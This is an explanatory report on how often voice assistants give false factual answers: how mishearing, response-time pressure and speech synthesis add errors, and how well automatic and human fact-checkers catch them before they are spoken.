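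Most of the 50 conversations in the sample contained no factual claims that needed checking. People asked for recipes, cities to visit, advice about feelings, and opinions on politics or morals. At most 18% of all the conversations contained one of the nine faulty responses. A voice assistant's error rate per request would be lower still, because so many requests are for timers, music and lights. A company could truthfully advertise a tiny error rate by including those requests in the total.

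To measure a voice product's error rate fairly, reviewers would start with a random sample of the factual questions people ask it. They would check what the assistant said aloud, record refusals separately, and count false claims added to correct answers. If about 2% of answers were wrong, a sample of 3,000 would be enough to estimate the rate to within half a percentage point. At ten minutes per answer, checking them would take one person about three months, and the company would have to repeat part of the work whenever it changed the model. An outside tester could do the same with questions from volunteers, but would need to ask the speaker each one aloud.

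## What speech adds to the risk of a false answer

Most of the error rates above come from typed questions and written answers. A voice assistant also has to recognise speech, start replying within a second or two and deliver the answer aloud, and each of these steps can cause mistakes that text tests don't measure. A NewsGuard audit by Blachez and colleagues tested voice products. On its neutral questions, ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live each repeated a falsehood 5% of the time, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*. The audit includes no results for the text versions, so it can't show how much speech adds to the risk.

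### The same questions in text and in voice

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison between voice systems and text models in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*. They reworded 1,000 SimpleQA questions for speech and had a synthetic voice read them out. The times below are averages across all five kinds of task in their benchmark.

| System | Input | Web search | Questions answered correctly | Time to first response |
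|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | Text | Yes | 48.3% | 4.5 s |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | Text | Yes | 49.5% | 35.9 s |
| GPT-realtime | Voice | No | 27.4% | 2.7 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | Yes | 31.6% | 26.7 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, audio version | Voice | Yes | 17.0% | 0.9 s |
| Amazon Nova Sonic | Voice | No | 1.3% | 0.9 s |

OpenAI's and Google's voice models answered a little over half as many questions correctly as their text models did. OpenAI's text model could search the web and its voice model couldn't, which makes that comparison unfair, though perhaps not by much. Google's AI Overviews, which work from search results, got 85% of SimpleQA questions right in October 2025, so text models that scored between 30% and 50% probably didn't search often.

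The lower scores could reflect refusals as well as false answers, and Lin and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two on these questions. But they found that GPT-realtime and Gemini's audio version ended without an answer less often than the average system, which suggests that wrong answers replaced many of the lost correct ones. Some right answers may also have counted as wrong, because the voice models' spoken answers were graded from automatic transcripts, which can garble names.

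The voice and text systems also used different models, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of speech. *IHBench* (2026) comes closer to isolating it by giving the same models the same tasks as audio and as transcripts. Across six configurations of Google's Gemini, the two scores were within two percentage points of each other. Nine configurations of open models, whose weights anyone can download, scored about eight points lower with audio. The tasks involved following a procedure after an interruption, not recalling facts. If the result also holds for facts, a company with a model as good as Gemini loses little accuracy by giving it audio, and most of the risk comes from using a weaker model for voice or giving it less time. OpenAI and Google have both released newer voice models since Lin and colleagues ran their test.

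### When the assistant mishears a name

Suppose someone asks how many people live in Murrieta, California, and speech recognition writes "Marietta", the name of a city in Georgia. The assistant finds a reliable page about Marietta and correctly reads out that city's population. The model has invented nothing, and a program that compares the answer with its source will pass it, but the listener now believes something false about Murrieta. Checking facts in advance doesn't help either, because the assistant will still use the entry for Marietta.

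*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), a month-long study of the older Alexa in people's homes, recorded a man asking about Joe Biden's family. Alexa transcribed this as "virus family" and described a virus. He later asked about the education of Joe Biden Sr., the president's father. Alexa transcribed this question correctly but described the education of "Joe Biden". The second error is harder to notice, because an answer about the son can easily pass for one about the father.

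Alexa+ still mishears users. In pogueman's *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, a review from the summer of 2026, Alexa+ asked how soon the reviewer needed a plumber and showed four possible replies on its screen. He chose "ASAP", and it answered, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq." Software that matched his answer against those four replies would probably have got this right. Amazon's video search can recover some misheard titles by matching them against its catalogue, but there is no list of possible subjects for a general question.

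The risk also varies with the speaker and the surroundings. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (2026) tested speech recognition on San Francisco street names and measured how far the recognised place was from the intended one. The distance was nearly twice as large for people whose primary language was not English as for people who spoke only English. In *τ-Voice*, a test of customer-service tasks, voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio and 26–38% with background noise and varied accents. GPT-5 completed 85% by text. The error rate for people with certain accents or in noisy places can therefore be much higher than the average.

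Getting the name wrong probably matters more than other transcription errors. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) tested five models on questions altered to resemble either voice transcripts or ordinary typing. The voice versions hurt performance more than the typed ones when the model had to work out an answer. Neither version was consistently worse on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, or TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

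Even occasional mishearing can add a lot to a low error rate. If speech recognition gets the subject wrong in 3% of questions, and the model answers 2% of correctly heard questions wrongly, the chance that a person doesn't get a right answer is

1 − 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 5%

Both rates are guesses, but in this example speech more than doubles the error rate even though the model stays the same. An assistant could reduce the harm by repeating the subject in its answer ("Marietta, Georgia, has..."), which takes about a second and lets the listener catch the mistake.

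### A second or two to answer

Lin and colleagues tested voice systems on five kinds of task, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. None of the systems that began replying within 1.5 seconds scored more than 11% on average. They argue that a voice model must commit to its first words almost at once, without the chance a text model has to draft and revise an answer before anyone sees it.

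Extra time to reason may not help voice assistants much with facts, though. GPT-5 took about eight times as long to respond at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy on the factual questions was only 1.2 percentage points higher. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account, since a model can't work out a birthday it never learned. Time pressure probably harms factual accuracy more by pushing companies toward smaller models and fewer searches than by limiting reasoning.

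A company's voice and text models can differ greatly. In April 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, with a self-reported knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Unless it searched, it had no information about the previous two years. An error rate measured on ChatGPT's text models at that time would have been little use to someone using voice mode.

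OpenAI replaced that model in July. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a voice model that handles the conversation and can pass searches and harder questions to GPT-5.5, a larger model. The voice model keeps talking until the result arrives, so the assistant can spend longer on an answer.

According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting answered 75.2% of questions correctly on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, compared with 0.7% for the old voice mode. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 84.2%, up from the old mode's 45.3%. These results are strong evidence that a voice product no longer has to be limited to what a fast model knows.

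It is less clear how much the design helps with ordinary facts. A BrowseComp question obviously needs a search, but a question about when a museum opened may look easy enough for the voice model to answer alone. To hand off the right questions, the voice model has to detect which ones it would probably get wrong, which is the same problem as deciding when to abstain. People on the free plan get a smaller voice model that can call only GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast version. OpenAI hasn't published how long answers take.

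### Transcribing first or taking in the audio directly

In what engineers call a cascade, separate models transcribe the question, answer it and read the answer aloud, as in the original ChatGPT Voice. Alternatively, a single model such as GPT-4o or its successors can take in the audio directly. A cascade lets a company use its best text model and inspect the written answer, but OpenAI found its cascade slow, and information got lost between the models.

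Tone of voice is the most obvious information lost, but direct models don't necessarily use it either. Liberman (2026), in *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, describes a study by Martijn Bartelds, Federico Bianchi and James Zou of four commercial voice systems. When a caller's words and tone disagreed, the systems generally responded to the words, even when they could recognise the tone if asked.

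Lin and colleagues built a cascade in which GPT-5 with web search answered questions and a second language model shortened the answers for speech. It got 31.0% of the factual questions right, more than any direct model they tested but 17 percentage points below GPT-5 on its own. Unsupported facts were 27 percentage points more common among its errors than among the average system's. Lin and colleagues trace such errors to inconsistencies between the reasoning and the narration. A company that uses a second model to shorten answers for speech should therefore check the shortened answers too.

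*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) found that four models all scored lower on spoken questions than on the same questions in text. Neither a cascade nor direct audio is always more accurate. For Qwen2.5-Omni, a small open model, a cascade beat direct audio by 7.5 points on a set of reasoning puzzles but did worse on spoken exam questions.

#### Questions that the recording cannot answer

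In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two designs can detect when a recording doesn't contain the answer to a question. They gave each system a recorded passage and a written question, and told it to decline if the passage didn't answer the question. The direct model was Qwen2-Audio. The cascade combined Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, with a Qwen text model of similar size.

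In the first trial, a synthetic voice read the passages, and a language model wrote the unanswerable questions. The cascade answered 2.5% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 17.5% for the direct model. The cascade refused 6.7% of the answerable questions, compared with 61.7% for the direct model.

The team then used human readers and unanswerable questions that people had written to look answerable. The cascade now answered 67.7% of these questions and the direct model answered 69.8%. To find out why, the team asked both systems the same questions about the same passages, once in a synthetic voice and once in a human voice.

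| Unanswerable questions that the system answered anyway | Cascade | Direct audio |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voice, questions written by a model | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Synthetic voice, questions written by people | 11.1% | 78.6% |
| Human voice, the same questions written by people | 65.9% | 72.2% |

The direct model invented more answers when the questions were harder, while the cascade invented more when the speakers were human. Whisper transcribed human speakers' "Monterey" as "Ontario" and "Khanbaliq" as "Can Balik". Nesterenko and colleagues don't show exactly how such errors lead to more invented answers. Possibly, a text model can detect that a name is missing when the transcript is clean, but may mistake another word for that name when the transcript is garbled.

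These rates count every answer to an unanswerable question, so they include unsupported answers that may have been true. They come from small open models with about seven billion parameters, and commercial products may do much better. People typed the questions, so the experiment didn't test misheard requests. It most closely resembles an assistant answering questions about a voicemail or a podcast.

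Lin and colleagues also used a synthetic voice, so their cascade might have done worse with real people. A company that tests its assistant only on generated speech may greatly underestimate the assistant's error rate.

Asking the direct model the same question repeatedly would not have exposed its made-up answers. In ten tries, it was consistent about whether to answer for 92% of the unanswerable questions, and a measure of how much its answers varied did no better than chance at predicting which ones it would answer. A simple program that read the model's internal state before it replied did better. Given one question the model would answer and one it would decline, the program could tell which was which about 77% of the time. The true figure could be anywhere from 67% to 86%, because the model tended to decline only 25 of the 235 questions.

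#### Whether facts learned from text are available to speech

A direct model usually starts as a text model that engineers then train on audio. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether SpiritLM, a speech model based on Meta's Llama 2, recalls facts the same way from speech as from text.

They used a method called causal tracing. They first gave the model a prompt such as "The capital of Italy is" and saved its internal activity. They then ran the prompt again with noise added to the subject, "Italy", which makes the right answer less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one component's saved activity. The effect of that component is

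P(right answer, noise, component restored) − P(right answer, noise)

A large effect means that the component helps to recall the fact. With text, the effects were strongest around the subject, in the same places as in the original text model. With speech, they were much weaker and more spread out, although some remained around the subject. The test used only prompts that the model could answer from speech, so recall seemed to work differently even when it succeeded.

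That might help explain why direct models get fewer facts right, but Modica and colleagues measured internal effects, not error rates. They studied one small open model, SpiritLM, with synthetic speech, and couldn't tell whether the cause was experimental noise or the way the model links speech to text. IHBench's results for Gemini suggest that larger commercial models may have less trouble.

### When a low score comes from declining

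*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tested ten audio models with 12,000 written questions about recordings of music, everyday sounds and speech. Every question was designed to provoke a fabricated answer. Half asked about the recording itself, such as how many times a cat meows in a clip of a doorbell, and the other half asked for related knowledge. An automatic judge, which agreed with human reviewers 90% of the time, marked a response as hallucinated if it contained any unsupported claim.

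Qwen2.5-Omni, the small open model, had an overall rate of 36.1%, almost the same as the 36.5% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the only closed commercial model in the test. On speech recordings alone, Qwen's rate was 27.7% and Gemini's was 14.7%. These speech rates are more relevant to voice assistants than the overall rates, though the questions are still far more misleading than ordinary ones.

On the knowledge questions the two models again had similar totals, but they failed in different ways.

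| Type of knowledge question | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for something nobody could know from the clip, such as which microphone recorded it | 1.4% | 34.2% |
| Asks for an obscure detail | 26.9% | 22.5% |
| Cites an invented reference work | 19.3% | 12.5% |
| Contains a false statement, such as that Alberta is a US state | 54.6% | 25.8% |
| All knowledge questions | 23.9% | 24.4% |

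Qwen2.5-Omni declined roughly three-quarters of the knowledge questions about sounds and speech. Declining is the right response when nobody could know the answer, so this lowered its hallucination rate. But it still hallucinated on 18.1% of the knowledge questions about speech, which is about seven in ten of those it didn't decline, if none of its refusals counted as hallucinations. In Lin and colleagues' test, the same model answered 1% of the factual questions correctly. Its low hallucination rate therefore doesn't make it a reliable source of facts, and a company comparing voice models should look at how often each one declines and how often it is right.

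Soi and colleagues also tried to make the models rely more on the recording. The most successful method computes the model's scores for each possible next word twice, with and without the audio. It then doubles the scores with audio and subtracts those without, which penalises words that the model would have chosen without the audio. This lowered the overall rate for all eight open models tested, from 50.5% to 32.8% in the best case. For Qwen2.5-Omni it made almost no difference overall, and fabrications became slightly more common on knowledge questions about speech, where relying more on the recording doesn't supply facts the model lacks.

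### What gets lost when the answer is spoken

Converting text to speech can introduce an error even when the model's text is right. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, has graders listen for errors such as "December 15th" spoken as "December 50th", or $150 as $115. Its checklist doesn't show how often these errors happen, but they matter because a short factual answer is often just a name or a number.

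A screen can expose such mistakes. When pogueman asked Alexa+ for the price of a MacBook Neo, it said $639 while the screen showed $696. The cause is unclear, and the two prices may have come from different listings. On a speaker without a screen, he would have heard only $639 and had no reason to question it.

Spoken answers also lack the links that let a reader check a written answer. ChatGPT Voice now shows cards on the phone for subjects such as weather and sports, but according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, which cites Bloomberg, OpenAI plans to sell a speaker with no screen in early 2027. An assistant on such a device could name its source aloud, though this would make the answer slightly longer.

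A spoken answer can mislead even when it names its source. Full Fact's *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* describes Alexa saying that Australia would have to pay the World Health Organization more than $5 billion a year under a pandemic treaty, and attributing this to the Australian Associated Press, which had published an article debunking the claim. Alexa had probably read out the claim without the verdict, which a reader who followed a link would have seen on the same page.

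## Whether false claims can be caught before they are spoken

Listeners can rarely check a spoken answer, so a company that wants to stop false claims has to catch them before the assistant speaks. Researchers have built many automatic checkers that could do this, but all of them let some false claims through and block some true ones. How much a checker helps depends on how often it makes each mistake and how many of the claims it checks are false.

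### What a checker lets through and what it blocks

Suppose a model writes 10,000 factual claims, 5% of them false, and a checker catches 80% of the false claims but also blocks 10% of the true ones.

| | Written | Spoken | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts | 9,500 | 8,550 | 950 |
| False facts | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,650 | 1,350 |

The checker cuts the share of the assistant's spoken claims that are false from 5% to 1.2%. Someone who hears five claims a day would still have about an 83% chance of hearing a false one within 30 days, if errors are independent. For every 10,000 claims it checks, the checker also blocks 950 true ones, and only 30% of the claims it blocks are false. True claims outnumber false ones by 19 to 1 before checking, so blocking 10% of the true ones removes more claims than blocking 80% of the false ones.

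As models improve, the same checker blocks more true facts for each false one it catches. If only 2% of the facts were false, it would block about six, up from 2.4.

The checker blocks 400 false facts and 950 true ones, so it is worth using only if a false fact does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a true one does good. In the earlier illustrations, that ratio was ten for a fun fact, nine for a question about food safety and one for a casual question. The checker would be worth using for fun facts and food safety, but it would make the assistant less useful for casual questions such as film dates.

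### Looking up each claim

The most direct check is to split an answer into separate claims and look each one up. Suppose a model writes this invented fun fact: "Gustave Eiffel, who was born in 1832, spent his seventieth birthday stuck in one of the Eiffel Tower's lifts."

A language model first splits the sentence into claims that make sense on their own: Eiffel was born in 1832, the Eiffel Tower has lifts, and Eiffel spent his seventieth birthday stuck in one of the Eiffel Tower's lifts. The checker then searches for each claim and collects the most relevant passages. Finally, a model compares each claim with its passages and labels it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

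The claims about the year of birth and the lifts pass easily. For the claim about the birthday, the search returns biographies of Eiffel and histories of the lifts, but none mentions the incident. If a newspaper had reported that Eiffel spent that day in another city, the checker could label the claim as refuted. Without such a report, the right label is "not enough information", and the company has to decide in advance what the assistant does next. The assistant can leave out a fun fact. If someone asked a question, it can give the supported part of the answer and say that it couldn't confirm the rest.

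The company should also base this decision on the weakest claim, not the average. Two of the three claims here are supported, but the unsupported one is the only reason to tell the story.

A true anecdote that appears only in an old printed biography would get the same label, "not enough information", as the invented one. If the company treats claims with this label as false, it loses true facts that few people have written about. If it treats them as true, it lets most inventions through, because nobody has published a denial of a story that was just made up. As an indication of how often evidence could be missing, *LLMpedia* (2026) found that Wikipedia had no article on 43% of the subjects in an encyclopedia written by a language model. The researchers searched a vetted list of 133 websites instead of the open web, which keeps out planted stories but leaves more claims unsettled.

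It is hard for checkers to distinguish refuted claims from unsettled ones. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that judges simple sentences whole and splits only complicated ones, because splitting can distort a claim or remove its context. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the checker scored 74% at separating supported sentences from all others, where guessing would score 50%. When it also had to separate refuted sentences from unsettled ones, it scored 57%, where guessing would score 33%.

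Giving a checker more to read didn't help. In a simplified version of ElementCheck, the model detected 16% of the unsupported sentences when it had ten search snippets, 11% when it had twenty, and 9% when it had passages from full web pages. Its performance improved only when it ran a second search for the specific part in doubt, which raised detection with ten snippets to 52%.

#### How many false claims get past

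The most efficient recent checker is a small model with eight billion parameters, described in *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). It is trained to group claims about the same subject and judge a group directly if it is confident. Otherwise, it searches and can reuse the results for related claims. The paper compares it with large models that judge claims without searching and with older checkers, including FActScore (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) and SAFE, a 2024 system that searches Google several times for each claim. The last column of the table below comes from a set of long answers that people had labelled.

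| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims it let through |
|---|---|---|
| EAVer | 3 | 36% |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | 16 | 36% |
| FActScore | 36 | 47% |
| SAFE | 107 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 61% |

Even the best checkers let through more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 did better from memory than FActScore and SAFE did with dozens of searches. Both of those checkers ran on GPT-4.1, so the quality of the model that reads the evidence probably matters at least as much as the amount of evidence.

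EAVer was less accurate on claims it had rated as medium confidence (67%) than on those rated low (80%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that obscure names lead to more precise searches than familiar subjects do. A system checking whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922, for example, may find pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and pick the wrong year. A misstated fact about a famous person can therefore be harder to catch than one about an obscure person, as long as a page about the obscure person exists.

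Wang and colleagues report both kinds of mistakes for ElementCheck, so its results can go into the calculation for 10,000 facts, 5% of them false. The table assumes ElementCheck would catch false facts as often as it caught unsupported sentences.

| Checker | False facts caught | True facts blocked | Error rate of what is spoken | Blocked facts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The illustration above | 80% | 10% | 1.2% | 30% |
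| ElementCheck with GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 13% | 2.6% | 18% |
| ElementCheck with GPT-5.1 | 80% | 33% | 1.6% | 11% |

With GPT-5.1, ElementCheck reached the illustration's 80% catch rate, but it also blocked a third of the true sentences. The test sentences came from long answers, many of them on specialist subjects. A checker might do better on 15-word facts, which contain fewer claims and depend less on context. Still, the illustration's 80% and 10% look optimistic for today's checkers.

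Most of these systems descend from FActScore, which Min and colleagues designed to grade models, not to block sentences. A model's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims

Min and colleagues calculated this for each biography a model wrote and took the average. ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023, ranging from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. An automatic version came within two percentage points of the human scores. That is close enough to rank models, because wrongly passed and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out in an average, but a listener could still hear a false claim that was wrongly passed. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), the instructions that FActScore uses to split text work poorly outside biographies, often producing claims that no source could confirm or refute.

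### Asking the same question several times

Some checkers don't need a source. If a model has learned a fact, it should give the same answer each time, and if it is guessing, its answers should vary. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures this variation. The system asks the question about ten times and groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The entropy is then

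SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose that a model, asked ten times when a museum opened, says 1986 six times, 1987 three times and 1985 once. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90. If all ten answers agreed it would be 0, and if all ten differed it would be ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The company picks a threshold and blocks any answer whose entropy is above it.

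Researchers usually grade such methods by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.79 for open models from 2023, such as Llama 2.

Newer results are much weaker. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, where it scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven sets of questions. On finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience, the factual recall test, it scored 0.51, no better than guessing. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found scores of 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering for four open models, though it used five answers per question instead of ten.

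A different signal worked better on the finance and law questions, scoring 0.72. Pawar and colleagues measured how much the average probability that GPT-5.4 assigned to its own words varied across the ten answers. No method was best on every test set, and most sets had 200 questions or fewer, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

Disagreement among a model's answers can also be a false alarm. When asked how many people sit on a criminal jury, a model may correctly say 6, 7, 12 or 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method flagged a correct answer because some attempts gave the full date and another gave only the year.

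#### Why repeated errors escape

The method cannot catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time. All ten answers then fall into one group, so p is 1 and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. A well-known fact also scores 0, so no threshold can separate the two. If a model learned the wrong opening year for a museum from a travel blog and repeats it ten times, that year gets the same score as a correct answer about the capital of France.

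In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all of them meant the same thing. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A score below 0.5 means that the wrong answers tended to look safer than the right ones. This can happen because right answers sometimes vary a little in meaning, while self-consistent errors have no variation by definition.

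Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many self-consistent ones. As models grow, this method therefore misses a larger share of their errors, which may explain part of the drop since 2024. In Pawar and colleagues' tests, between 39% and 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations led to answers that all had the same meaning. The upper figure may be inflated because they grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, and two sentences that differ by one digit can have almost identical embeddings.

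Rewording the question doesn't expose every false claim. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that errors that persist when the wording changes are harder both to detect and to correct. It calls these persistent errors "confabulations", while Farquhar and colleagues use the word for errors that vary from one answer to the next.

Some repeated errors come from mistakes in the training text, and later training can add others. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models on factual questions and rewarded every attempt with a right final answer. The reasoning behind a right answer often contained false statements, and the reward reinforced those too. In multiple-choice tests, the models then picked these falsehoods about 4.8 percentage points more often than before, compared with 0.2 points for falsehoods from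 questions outside the training. The increase was almost the same when the model had retracted the statement in its reasoning. The effect is small, and picking a falsehood from a list is easier than producing one unprompted. But companies train models this way, and the models also became less likely to abstain on the same points.

### Reading the model's internal activity

While a model writes, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers. A small program called a probe, trained on statements labelled true or false, can use these numbers to predict whether a statement is true. The model produces the numbers anyway, so the check adds almost no delay.

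Li and colleagues compared 16 detection methods and found that probes did best on question answering. The top probe for each of the four models scored between 0.78 and 0.82, well above semantic entropy, though no single probe was best for all four models. Li and colleagues trained and tested the probes on questions from the same collections, an advantage the probes would probably lose in a voice assistant.

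Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, showed that a probe's accuracy depends on the sentences used to test it. They repeated a 2023 experiment in which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on sentences built from templates. Some of the false sentences were absurd, such as one about flying zebras. On sentences of this kind, the probe was right 83% of the time for Llama 2. When Servedio and colleagues replaced the absurd falsehoods with ones that were plausible to the model, accuracy fell to between 74% and 77%.

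They then trained and tested probes on answers the models had written themselves. They had each model answer each trivia question ten times and kept the questions it got right about half the time. The probes' average accuracy was 56% to 59% for Llama 2 and 56% to 58% for OPT, an older model from Meta, depending on the layer. Guessing would give about 50%.

These were small models from 2022 and 2023, and the questions were chosen because the models answered them inconsistently. Li and colleagues' better results for newer models suggest that the method has some promise. But an assistant most needs help with answers that its model generates itself and gets right only some of the time, so a probe's score on template sentences is a poor guide to its usefulness. A company also needs access to a model's internals to use a probe on it. Amazon could build one for its Nova models, but would probably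 need Anthropic's help to build one for Claude.

### Having a second model judge the answer

If one model makes an error every time, a different model is less likely to share it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. This is a good reason to have a model from another company or family check the answer.

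A judge may still accept an error that it wouldn't have made itself. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the judges without search accepted 41% to 97% of the unsupported claims, and the small models accepted the most. Models tend to accept claims that sound plausible, as most invented facts do.

Tan and colleagues got better results by having a second model read the first one's answer. They trained a probe on the second model's internal activity and combined its score with that of a probe on the first model. On self-consistent errors, this raised AUROC from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. In a smaller comparison of second models, a larger one from a different family helped most. These probes were also trained on questions from the same collection.

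A language model used as a judge can be about as reliable as an expert on a narrow task, such as deciding whether a film fits a request to Alexa+. To judge facts, it should have the retrieved source to compare the answer with.

### What human fact-checkers add

People can phone a museum, read a printed biography or recognise that two sources copied the same mistake, but this is slow. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's checks took up to 30 minutes per claim.

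Checking against a single source is much cheaper. Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to compare biographies with Wikipedia, which cost about $4 per biography. Each biography contained 26 to 41 claims, so checking a claim cost roughly 10 to 15 cents. Fun facts would cost more because each one may need its own search. Checking 10,000 of them would cost about $33,000 at ten minutes per fact and $20 an hour.

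Human checkers also make mistakes. Two freelancers who labelled the same claims agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on which model had written the biography. Min and colleagues later re-examined 30 claims from the search engine Perplexity that the freelancers had marked as unsupported, and found that three of the labels were wrong. Typically, the information was on Wikipedia, but not on the person's own page.

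An automatic checker can reduce the work if people review only the facts it blocks. In the opening calculation, reviewing the 1,350 blocked facts at ten minutes each would take 225 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for every fact. If the reviewers made no mistakes, they would restore all 950 true facts that had been blocked. But they would not see the 100 false facts that the checker had passed, so about 1% of what the assistant said would still be false.

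### Checking speech instead of text

When a single model produces the audio directly, there is no written answer to check, so a checker must either analyze the recording itself or transcribe it first. *Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested both options on about 12,000 news items in English, Russian and Kazakh. Some were original articles, and in others a language model had inserted inventions, contradictions or distortions. The team converted every item to synthetic speech and then transcribed it.

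Transcription made detection harder, mostly where the transcripts were poor. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines the share of altered and unaltered articles a detector identifies with how often its labels are right. Both detectors are text models the team trained for the task.

| Language | Words wrong in the transcript | mDeBERTa, original text → transcript | RemBERT, original text → transcript |
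|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.86 → 0.82 |
| Russian | 9% | 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.85 → 0.77 |
| Kazakh | 34% | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.78 |

Off-the-shelf models that accept audio did much worse. Of five that the team tried, only Google's Gemma-3n beat the score for giving every article the same label, and it did so on transcripts. The results don't show whether using audio directly works better than transcribing it first, because the audio tests used a different mix of articles and some models may have processed only the beginning of each recording. Half of the recordings lasted more than a minute and a half.

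The trained detectors' high scores are also less useful than they look. The detectors had no source to compare an article with, so they had to rely on its wording. In the training data, people had written all the true articles and a language model had written all the false ones. To find out what the detectors had learned, Aristombayeva and colleagues had a model rewrite true Russian articles without changing any facts. RemBERT flagged 35% of the originals and 100% of the rewrites, while mDeBERTa flagged 22% and 59%.

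In a rebuilt voice assistant, RemBERT would therefore block almost every answer, true or false. Both detectors did respond partly to truth, since they flagged nearly all the false articles written by people. But a company that buys a detector should test it on true sentences from its own assistant before trusting any published score.

### Checking in advance and checking live

Which of these methods an assistant can use depends on how much time it has. If it volunteers facts from a prepared list, the check can take minutes or days. When someone asks it a question, it has a second or two to both produce and check the answer.

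| Method | Extra work for one short claim | Practical during a conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Almost none | Yes, if the company runs the model itself |
| Second model as judge | One model call | Yes, with a fast model |
| Claim check with one search | A few model calls and a search | Sometimes |
| Semantic entropy | About ten answers, then grouping | Only if the answers run in parallel |
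| SAFE | Up to 13 model calls and searches | No |
| Human fact-checker | Minutes to half an hour | No |

Short answers make live checking easier. ElementCheck needed about 26 model calls and 21 searches per answer, but those answers had 17 or 18 sentences to check, which works out to about one and a half calls and one search per sentence. If each step took half a second, which is a guess, a one-sentence answer might be delayed by a second or two. SAFE's 13 steps would take more than six seconds at the same speed, because each new search depends on the results of the previous one.

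A company can shorten the average wait by running a fast check on every answer and a slower search only on the answers it flags. If the fast check had the catch and false-alarm rates used in the opening calculation, only 13.5% of answers would have to wait for a search. The search would clear many of the true answers that the fast check had flagged, but it couldn't catch the false ones that the fast check had missed. Self-consistent errors would probably be common among those.

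For prepared facts, a company can instead require every fact to pass two different checkers. If each one catches 80% of false facts and blocks 10% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent, only 20 of the 500 false facts get past both. The error rate falls to about 0.3%, but 1,805 true facts are also blocked. In practice, more than 20 false facts would get through because both checkers would miss some of the same ones, such as a false story that appears on several websites. Losing true facts matters little here, because the model can write more, and each fact that passes can be read to any number of listeners without another check until it goes out of date.

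A live checker can't draw on more candidates in the same way, because the person wants an answer to one particular question. When it blocks a true answer, the person hears "I don't know" or has to wait. The company therefore has to set the checker to block fewer answers, which means it will also catch fewer false claims.

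## Whether listeners notice errors, and what errors do to trust

Some false claims will get past any checker. Listeners who don't notice them end up misinformed and go on trusting the assistant too much. Noticing an error makes a listener less likely to believe the claim, but they may also trust the assistant less afterwards. A company that looks only at complaints and ratings will see this loss of trust but not the false beliefs left by errors that listeners didn't notice.

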